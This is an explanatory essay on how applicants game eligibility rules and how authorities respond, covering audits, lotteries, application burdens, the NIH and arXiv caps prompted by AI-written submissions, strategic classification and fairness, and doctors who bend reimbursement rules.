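Audits work poorly with a raised threshold. With a 10% audit chance and a penalty of 2, the authority could keep out all undeserving applicants with a threshold of 85 instead of 100. But deserving applicants between 50 and 85 would still have to fake, and auditors would fine some of the people the programme was set up to help. A graduated rule avoids this because nobody needs to lie. An expected penalty of 0.30 for any lie, however small, would also act as the fixed cost described earlier. The chance of acceptance could then jump at 50, which would reduce the share of deserving applicants who lose out from 12.5% to 6%.

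### Checking before and after the award

Officials who check answers before an award can punish a lie by refusing the benefit. If they check afterwards, the applicant may already have enjoyed it. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) points out that this limits the available punishment. A transplanted heart is the extreme case, because no authority will take it back.

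Losing the benefit is also often a weak punishment, because an ineligible applicant who lies and is caught ends up no worse off than if they had been honest. In the example, applicants facing a 10% chance of an audit and no further penalty would still fake up to 45 points.

A lottery can make that punishment stronger by giving honest people something to lose. *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (2024) studies an authority that can check only a limited number of reports. Its solution awards places to the highest reports on merit, subject to audits, and puts the remaining applicants and places into a lottery. Everyone who reports honestly has at least a guaranteed chance φ of a place. If a report wins with probability P, the authority audits it with probability

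A = P − φ

A liar who makes that report keeps the place only if there is no audit, which happens with probability P − A = φ. Lying therefore gives no better chance of a place than the honest minimum.

Suppose that 100 families apply for 40 flats and the council can afford 20 audits. If it allocates every flat, it needs 40 − 100φ audits, so φ, the chance guaranteed to every family, must be at least 20%. A report that is certain to win a flat then has an 80% chance of being audited. With 40 audits, the council could check every winner and would not need to guarantee anyone a chance. With none, it would have to give every family the same 40% chance. Each additional audit therefore lets the council allocate flats slightly more by need.

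These calculations assume that an audit reveals the truth and that the authority knows how needs vary across the population. Dai and colleagues drop the second assumption. They study an authority that awards one item in each of many rounds, always choosing from the same group of recipients, and can audit the winner only after the award. It can't fine anyone, but it can penalise a recipient who lied by treating them less favourably in later rounds.

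Auditing a fixed share of winners works in this setting but requires many audits. Dai and colleagues instead adjust the audit rate to what the authority has learned, and invite recipients to flag estimates that seem biased. The expected number of audits then grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the bound for a million rounds is twice that for a thousand. The total loss from giving items to the wrong recipients stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the number of rounds. But both bounds rise steeply with the number of recipients, and doubling that number multiplies the bound on audits by about eight.

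The result suits a food bank that supplies the same dozen charities every week. It is little help when a family applies for housing once, because the council has no later round to punish a lie. It also assumes that each recipient's need varies around a fixed pattern, which would not hold for a charity whose town has just lost its main employer. The guarantee covers only one way recipients could reasonably behave, and they might behave in another.

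### Making people apply

An authority can also discourage people from claiming by making them queue, travel or fill in forms. Economists call such requirements ordeals. The hope is that people who need the benefit will put up with the trouble and others won't.

*Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2016) compared two ways of enrolling poor families in a cash programme across 400 Indonesian villages. In some villages, officials followed the normal procedure of listing likely candidates, giving them an asset test and automatically enrolling those who passed. In others, families had to apply at a registration site before taking the same test. The families who received the benefit were substantially poorer in the villages where they had to apply.

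The researchers also made applying harder by placing some registration sites further away and, in some villages, requiring both husband and wife to attend. These additional burdens did not improve targeting further. According to their model of the decision to apply, most of the gain came from better-off families who did not apply because they expected to fail the asset test.

The result therefore depends on the test as well as the trip. A small burden deters better-off families who could pass only through a lucky error, but not those who know how to cheat. Suppose that the benefit is worth 1, applying costs 0.10, and a better-off family has a 5% chance of passing because of an error in the formula. Its expected benefit is 0.05, less than the cost of applying, so it doesn't apply, while a poor family with an 80% chance does. But if the better-off family can hide its assets for 0.30 and be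 sure of passing, it gains 0.60 by applying.

Burdens can also keep out the people a programme is for. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) studied closures of the US Social Security offices that help people apply for disability benefits. In the surrounding areas, applications fell by 10% but the number of recipients fell by 16%. If 1,000 people used to apply and 500 succeeded, that would mean 100 fewer applications and 80 fewer awards, so 80% of the people who gave up would have succeeded, compared with 50% of all applicants. Some of the fall in awards may instead have come from people who still applied but made a worse case without help. Either way, the closures kept out people who met the programme's standards, with the largest effects among those with little education and moderately severe conditions.

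An experiment with American food assistance suggests the opposite. In *Take-Up and Targeting* (2019), Finkelstein and Notowidigdo followed 30,000 elderly people who were probably eligible but had not enrolled. Over nine months, 6% of those left alone enrolled, compared with 11% of those who received a letter about their eligibility and 18% of those who were also offered help with the application. The additional enrollees had higher incomes and were healthier than those who enrolled without prompting. The ordinary application burdens had thus kept out somewhat less needy people. But they were probably still eligible, so an authority that wants to reach everyone who qualifies would consider their exclusion a failure.

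Whether a burden helps depends on who finds it hard. A morning in a queue costs a well-paid worker more in wages than a low-paid one, but a long form may be a minor nuisance for an accountant and impossible for someone who reads poorly. Illness can make someone both more deserving and less able to apply. Before adding a burden, an authority could survey eligible people who never applied to find out what stopped them.

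Proving need is also a burden, and it can undermine honesty if it is too heavy for honest applicants. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) examines how to divide a fixed sum among claimants who bear one cost for each true unit they claim and another for each false one. With N claimants, honesty requires that a true unit cost at most 1/N to claim and a false one at least 1 − 1/N. If four claimants are dividing a relief fund, each true euro must cost at most 25 cents to claim and each false one at least 75 cents. Demanding more documents from everybody may raise both costs, so the most useful documents are those that honest claimants already have but dishonest ones would have to forge.

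### When writing an application costs almost nothing

Many programmes have relied on the effort of writing an application to limit how many they receive. Suppose that a research grant is worth 200 days of work to a scientist and an application takes 20 days to write. Only scientists who think they have more than a 10% chance will apply. If a language model cuts the work to one day, a 0.5% chance is enough. Reviewers then receive many more weak applications, and a scientist's willingness to write one is no longer much evidence of its quality.

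When proposals take little effort to write, scientists can also apply many times, which causes the same problem as repeated draws in a lottery. If reviewers fund a weak proposal by mistake 3% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a scientist who sends 40 such proposals has a 70% chance of at least one grant. With six proposals, the chance is 17%.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, limits each lead investigator to six applications per calendar year, excluding those for training grants and conferences. The limit applies to applications due from 25 September 2025. NIH (2025) cites evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. Few investigators had been averaging more than six a year, so the limit affects few people. NIH also does not consider applications substantially written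 by AI to be the applicants' original ideas. If it detects such writing after an award, it may withhold funds or end the grant.

The limit is much easier to enforce than the ban on machine-written text. NIH can count applications, but it has to infer who or what wrote them, and an honest researcher could lose a grant if NIH infers wrongly.

arXiv, a free online archive where scientists post papers before peer review, faced a similar problem on a larger scale. It doesn't award money, but its volunteer moderators have only so much time. Submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the latter generated almost 9,000 support tickets, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, the archive's announcement of a new limit. From 1 October 2026, each submitter may send two new papers a month. Boboris explains that there used to be a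 practical limit to how fast anyone could produce independent papers, that AI has put it in doubt, and that the cap is a stopgap while arXiv works out better rules.

Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that in October, the cap's first month, arXiv received about 42,000 papers, roughly 4% more than in September. The cap may still have had an effect, since submissions might have grown faster without it. But a cap restrains only people who would have exceeded it. If 30,000 people send one paper each and 1,000 people send five, a limit of two cuts the total from 35,000 to 32,000. A 10% increase in the number of people sending one paper would cancel that reduction.

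The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit. NIH's rule is harder to avoid this way because it also covers investigators who lead an application jointly, although a laboratory could still name a junior colleague as the sole leader.

A cap on submissions can partly replace effort as a screen. A scientist who has five draft papers but may submit only two will probably send the best two. Rejected papers also count towards arXiv's limit, as Avasthi (2026) notes in a critical blog post, so a careless submission can take the place of a better one. But this matters only to people with more papers than the limit allows, so someone who produces one worthless paper a month gives up nothing by sending it.

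Avasthi objects that the cap makes the pace of published science depend on how much time moderators have rather than on how much science people do. A researcher who uses AI to produce six sound results in a month has to hold four of them back, while someone with two poor papers can post both. The objection is fair, and it applies to any limit on the number of applications that ignores their quality. It is stronger if more of the papers above the limit are sound, but that number can't be worked out from the cap or the monthly totals.

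arXiv also punishes some careless use of AI directly. Authors who submit unchecked output from a language model risk a year's suspension, and CERN Courier (2026) lists the kinds of evidence that count, such as references to papers that don't exist. Moderators can verify this sort of evidence quickly, and an honest author can easily avoid producing it. But the penalty deters only carelessness. An author who checks the references can still submit a machine-written paper with nothing new in it.

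Limits on the number of applications are less useful for welfare benefits, since a family usually needs only one successful claim. If applications become easier to write, that could help people who struggle with forms, as the helpers in the food assistance experiment did. It would also make it easier for people who aren't in need to write a persuasive letter about hardship. An office that has relied on such letters would then have to give more weight to facts it can check, such as a court's eviction order or a school's list of pupils.

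## Who gains and loses from gaming, and when it corrects a bad rule

When places are limited, someone who gets one with a false score usually takes it from somebody else. If a family fakes hardship to get the last council flat, the next family on the list goes without and may never find out why.

Gaming also tends to favour people with money, advice or contacts. *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* (Bong, 2026) gives the example of a subsidised programme that helps people build a credit record. Applicants can improve their record by becoming an authorised user of someone else's credit card, which changes little about their finances. Applicants whose parents have good credit can do this easily, while those who know nobody willing to share an account cannot do it at all. In Denmark, the pupils who lost school places to others using false addresses came from less well-off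 families than those who took the places.

### What it costs to be recognised

Honest applicants can also lose when an authority makes its rule stricter to keep gamers out. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) measures this loss as social burden, which is the lowest cost at which a qualified person could get accepted, averaged over all qualified people. The cost is zero for anyone who already passes, and the average includes people who would give up instead.

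In the earlier example, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, applicants who score 50 or more are deserving, and faking each point uses up 2% of the benefit's value. A threshold of 50 imposes no social burden, while a threshold of 100 uses up half the benefit's value, on average, for deserving applicants.

Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable in their model. Any threshold that is more accurate than the one the authority would choose if nobody gamed also increases the social burden. They recommend a compromise for disaster aid, where victims may find it very hard to change their records but false claims use up money that others need.

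The trade-off may be less strict in practice. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) reports experiments in which models with similar accuracy imposed very different burdens, and the most accurate models imposed consistently lower burdens than moderately accurate ones. An authority choosing between similarly accurate rules could therefore compare the burdens they place on qualified applicants.

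### When one group can game more cheaply

Suppose the example has two groups of equal size with the same spread of scores, but faking costs 0.02 a point in group A and 0.04 in group B. Members of A will fake up to 50 points, and members of B only up to 25.

| Threshold | A gets in from a natural score of | B gets in from a natural score of | Social burden on A | Social burden on B |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
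| 75 | 25 | 50 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 87.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

B's burden is always twice A's, so the gap between them widens as the threshold rises. No single threshold is right for both groups. At 87.5, the authority accepts undeserving members of A and refuses deserving members of B. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) proves more generally that even an authority that knows each group's costs will make both kinds of mistake if it has to use one rule for everybody.

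Bong shows that the best compromise depends on the authority's aim. If the value of helping someone is their score minus 50, a threshold of 87.5 produces the most total value. An authority that refused to accept anyone undeserving would choose 100, and half the deserving members of B would get nothing. Separate thresholds of 100 for A and 75 for B would select exactly the right people. But the authority would have to know who belongs to which group, and the law often forbids different rules for groups defined by, say, race or sex.

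The authority could instead help group B with the costs, for instance by paying for test preparation, but Hu and colleagues find that this can backfire. In the example, a subsidy that halves B's cost to 0.02 raises the best single threshold from 87.5 to 100. Members of B with scores between 50 and 75 gain, but those above 75 have to spend more or are no better off. The group's average gain from the programme stays at 0.25 per person, and group A loses. Hu and colleagues show that in some cases both groups are worse off and only the authority benefits.

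Burdens can also differ even when raising a score is equally hard for everyone, because some qualified people start further from the threshold. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that, among borrowers who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. A lender that raises its threshold to guard against gaming therefore demands more from creditworthy Black borrowers than from creditworthy white ones. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) points out that accepting the same share of qualified people from each group does not solve this. If a lender refuses one in five qualified people in both groups, those refused may be 5 points short of the threshold in one group and 25 points short in the other.

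Sometimes the authority would do better to ask for less. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) models an employer who sees applicants' credentials and also asks for written material, which some applicants can polish much more easily than others. As these differences grow, the written material becomes almost useless for choosing whom to hire, yet the effort of producing it can cancel out nearly all of the job's value to applicants. The paper proposes accepting applicants with strong credentials directly and letting some of the others choose whether to submit written material. A council could likewise accept clear cases using court and school records, and ask for hardship letters only from families whom those records miss. The model assumes that, among people with equal credentials, skill at polishing an application is unrelated to skill at the job.

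### Similar people on either side of a line

A fixed threshold treats nearly equal applicants differently, and *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (Zuo and Khalili, 2026) shows that gaming moves the dividing line but doesn't remove it. If the threshold is 100 and faking each point costs everyone 0.02, an applicant at 50 spends 1.00 and gets the benefit, while one at 49 gets nothing because spending 1.02 isn't worthwhile. The paper proves that, under fairly general conditions, any fixed threshold creates a jump in both outcomes and costs between similar applicants.

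They suggest drawing the threshold at random from a range. If the authority draws it evenly from 90 to 100 and applicants respond after learning the threshold, an applicant at 45 has a 50% chance of getting in and one at 46 has a 60% chance. This makes selection less accurate because some undeserving applicants now get in. Unlike the graduated lottery described earlier, this method doesn't stop people from faking.

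A promise to treat similar people similarly may give applicants a new way to game the criteria. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) argues that applicants may then copy accepted applicants who resemble them.

Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, examine a different conflict, between two standards of fairness for groups. Suppose a tax office waives audits for 80% of honest taxpayers and 20% of dishonest ones in each of two groups. This meets the first standard, that people who behave alike should have the same chance of a waiver whichever group they belong to. But if 60% of one group and 30% of the other are honest, 86% of those with a waiver in the first group are honest, compared with 63% in the other. This breaks the second standard, that a waiver should be equally reliable evidence of honesty in both groups. Earlier research had shown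 that an authority generally can't meet both standards while the groups' behaviour differs.

Penn and Patty point out that behaviour can change. If a larger reward for a waiver raised honesty in the second group to 60%, the tax office could meet both standards. However, when one group finds compliance consistently harder, this works only if the same decision brings different rewards to different groups, which many people would consider unfair. The argument also covers only people who really change what they do, so it does not help correct for households that hide their televisions.

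### How many poor families the formulas miss

The case against gaming is weaker when the official score is a poor guide to need. *Hit and Miss* (Kidd and Athias, 2020) used national household surveys to check who received benefits in 25 low- and middle-income countries. The table gives some of the exclusion errors it reports for programmes with a proxy means test, which Kenya combined with community selection.

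| Programme | Intended recipients it missed |
|---|---:|
| Peru, Juntos | 46% |
| Georgia, Targeted Social Assistance | 53% |
| Kenya, Hunger Safety Net Programme | 70% |
| Pakistan, Benazir Income Support Programme | 73% |
| Indonesia, Program Keluarga Harapan | 82% |
| Guatemala, Mi Bono Seguro | 96% |

For Kenya, Kidd and Athias also give an inclusion error of 70% of recipients. This equals the exclusion error because of how they define intended recipients. If a programme covers 10% of households, they count the poorest 10% as its intended recipients, so each place given to a household outside that group leaves out one inside it. Doing well on this measure is hard for small programmes. A programme that chose 5% of households at random would miss 95% of its intended recipients.

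Kidd and Athias favour universal benefits, and their figures combine errors in the formula with out-of-date records, corruption and any gaming. A study of African countries summarised by the IMF (2017) is more favourable to proxy means tests, finding that in most cases they could at least halve the share of benefits going to people who were not poor, but would also exclude many who were.

Brazil's Bolsa Família had the lowest error of any programme aimed at the poorest, at 44%. Families declared their own income, and the state did not check it. Kidd and Athias attribute much of this success to quotas that directed places to poorer municipalities. Even so, a rule that was very easy to cheat did no worse than formulas based on assets that surveyors could inspect.

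### When gaming would improve the result

A formula can wrongly refuse half of the poor and still refuse mostly households that are not poor, so a family that games its way in may not be poor either. Suppose that a programme has 250 places for 1,000 households, of which 250 are poor, and gives half the places to poor households. Half of the recipients are then poor, but only 125 of the 750 refused households are, or 17%. If 60 refused households chosen at random took the places of 60 random recipients, the programme would on average gain 10 poor households and lose 30. Gaming would increase the number of poor recipients only if more than half of the gamers were poor.

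The effect of gaming depends on who games and whom they displace, and neither group is random. If both groups are close to the threshold, they are probably about equally poor, and gaming does little good or harm. It helps most when the people who game have needs that the formula leaves out, such as caring for a sick child or repaying a large debt.

Bong sets out the calculation for programmes with room for everyone who qualifies. Gaming then raises the total benefit if the people it lets in gain more, taken together, than any whom the programme harms. Where places are limited, the comparison has to include those who lose out:

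net effect = total need of those who get in − total need of those they displace

A programme with a fixed budget has the same problem even without an official limit on places. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* explains that each recipient who isn't poor uses money that could have helped someone who is.

The Georgian evidence partly supports the case for gaming, because the families who responded to the threshold earned somewhat less than others in the study. McConnell and Millán-Quijano also found that families who sought reassessment later spent more on their children, including on clothes, and found no increase in spending on alcohol or tobacco. But how a family spends money doesn't show whether it needed the money more than another family would have. The evidence on Danish school places weighs against the case for gaming.

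To show that gaming had reduced targeting error, researchers would need to work out who would have received the benefit if everyone had been honest. They would then compare the living standards of households that got in by gaming with those of households that lost out, using a survey that doesn't affect anyone's benefits. Any reduction in error might not last, because an authority that discovers the gaming may raise the threshold for everybody. An appeal that lets a family show its medical bills could correct the same mistake without rewarding families that are merely good at hiding things.

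### Doctors who bend rules for a patient

Many professionals who bend a rule believe they are correcting it. For *Physician Manipulation of Reimbursement Rules for Patients* (2000), Wynia, Cummins and colleagues surveyed 720 American doctors about three ways of getting an insurer to pay for care: exaggerating how ill a patient was, changing the diagnosis on the bill, and reporting symptoms the patient did not have. Of the doctors surveyed, 39% said they had used at least one of these tactics "sometimes" or more often in the past year.

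Doctors were more likely to game the system if they believed that good care required it or if their patients had asked them to deceive an insurer. Worry about prosecution made no detectable difference. In a later survey, *Lying to Insurance Companies* (2004), Werner and colleagues found that 26% of prospective jurors approved of such deception, compared with 11% of doctors. Both surveys are too old to show how common the practice is today.

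A patient has good reason to want a doctor who takes their side. The doctor, unlike the insurer, has examined the patient, and a written rule can't anticipate every illness. If an appeal would take months and the patient needs treatment this week, following the rule may do serious harm.

But the doctor doesn't know who else is affected. An insurer spreads the cost of an additional scan over everyone who pays premiums, but when a false report moves a patient up a transplant list, another patient misses out on an organ. If the transplant raises the first patient's chance of survival by 30 percentage points and would have raised the other's by 50, the lie does more harm than good, even though the doctor did the best for their own patient. Patients whose doctors refuse to lie also fall behind for a reason unrelated to their health.

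Bending a rule is therefore much harder to justify for organs than for insurance, and harder still if the doctor can openly ask for an exception. A false diagnosis can also mislead the next doctor who reads the patient's file. Asking openly avoids this and lets the people in charge learn what the rule has missed.

### Responses that designers want

Designers sometimes hope that people will respond to a rule. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes improvement from gaming by comparing the outcome with what it would have been if the person had not responded. Improvement changes both the decision and the outcome the authority cares about, whereas gaming changes only the decision.

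Practising algebra makes a pupil better at mathematics, so a school that rewards completed exercises may get more capable pupils. Similarly, the English target for emergency waiting times seems to have saved lives because long waits were harmful. The number of books at home, in the earlier example, is only correlated with success at school.

Designers often struggle to tell which kind of proxy they have. Miller and colleagues discuss a company that hires programmers partly on their contributions to open-source software. If contributing makes people better programmers, rewarding it is useful. If good programmers simply contribute more, the company will get more contributions but no more skill. A survey showing that skill and contributions go together can't distinguish between these possibilities. Miller and colleagues prove that finding rules that reliably encourage improvement is at least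 as hard as working out what causes what.

Rewarding a proxy that doesn't cause the outcome can still encourage people to improve the outcome itself, if that is the easiest way to change the proxy. For example, passing a reading test doesn't make a child literate, but if cheating is difficult, learning to read may be the easiest way to pass.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when a designer can shift this balance. In their example, a student can study, cheat on a test or copy homework answers. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both the test and the homework, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. Cheating raises the test score fastest, but matching the effect of one hour of studying on both scores would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 of copying.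 If points add up in proportion to the hours spent, a teacher can make studying the best choice by making the test worth between a third and two-thirds of the grade.

If studying added only 1 point to each mark, the student could match an hour of studying with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 of copying. No set of weights would then make studying worthwhile. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a more complicated formula would not help either, as long as higher marks never lower the grade. The teacher would have to make cheating harder or find a measure that studying improves more.

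Need-based services rarely have such a response to encourage, since nobody wants families to become poorer to qualify. Designers can at least avoid proxies that push people towards harmful choices. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's concern about a tool that predicts which children are at risk, based partly on their families' use of public services. Parents who know this may avoid food stamps or public housing for fear that officials will class them as a danger to their children.
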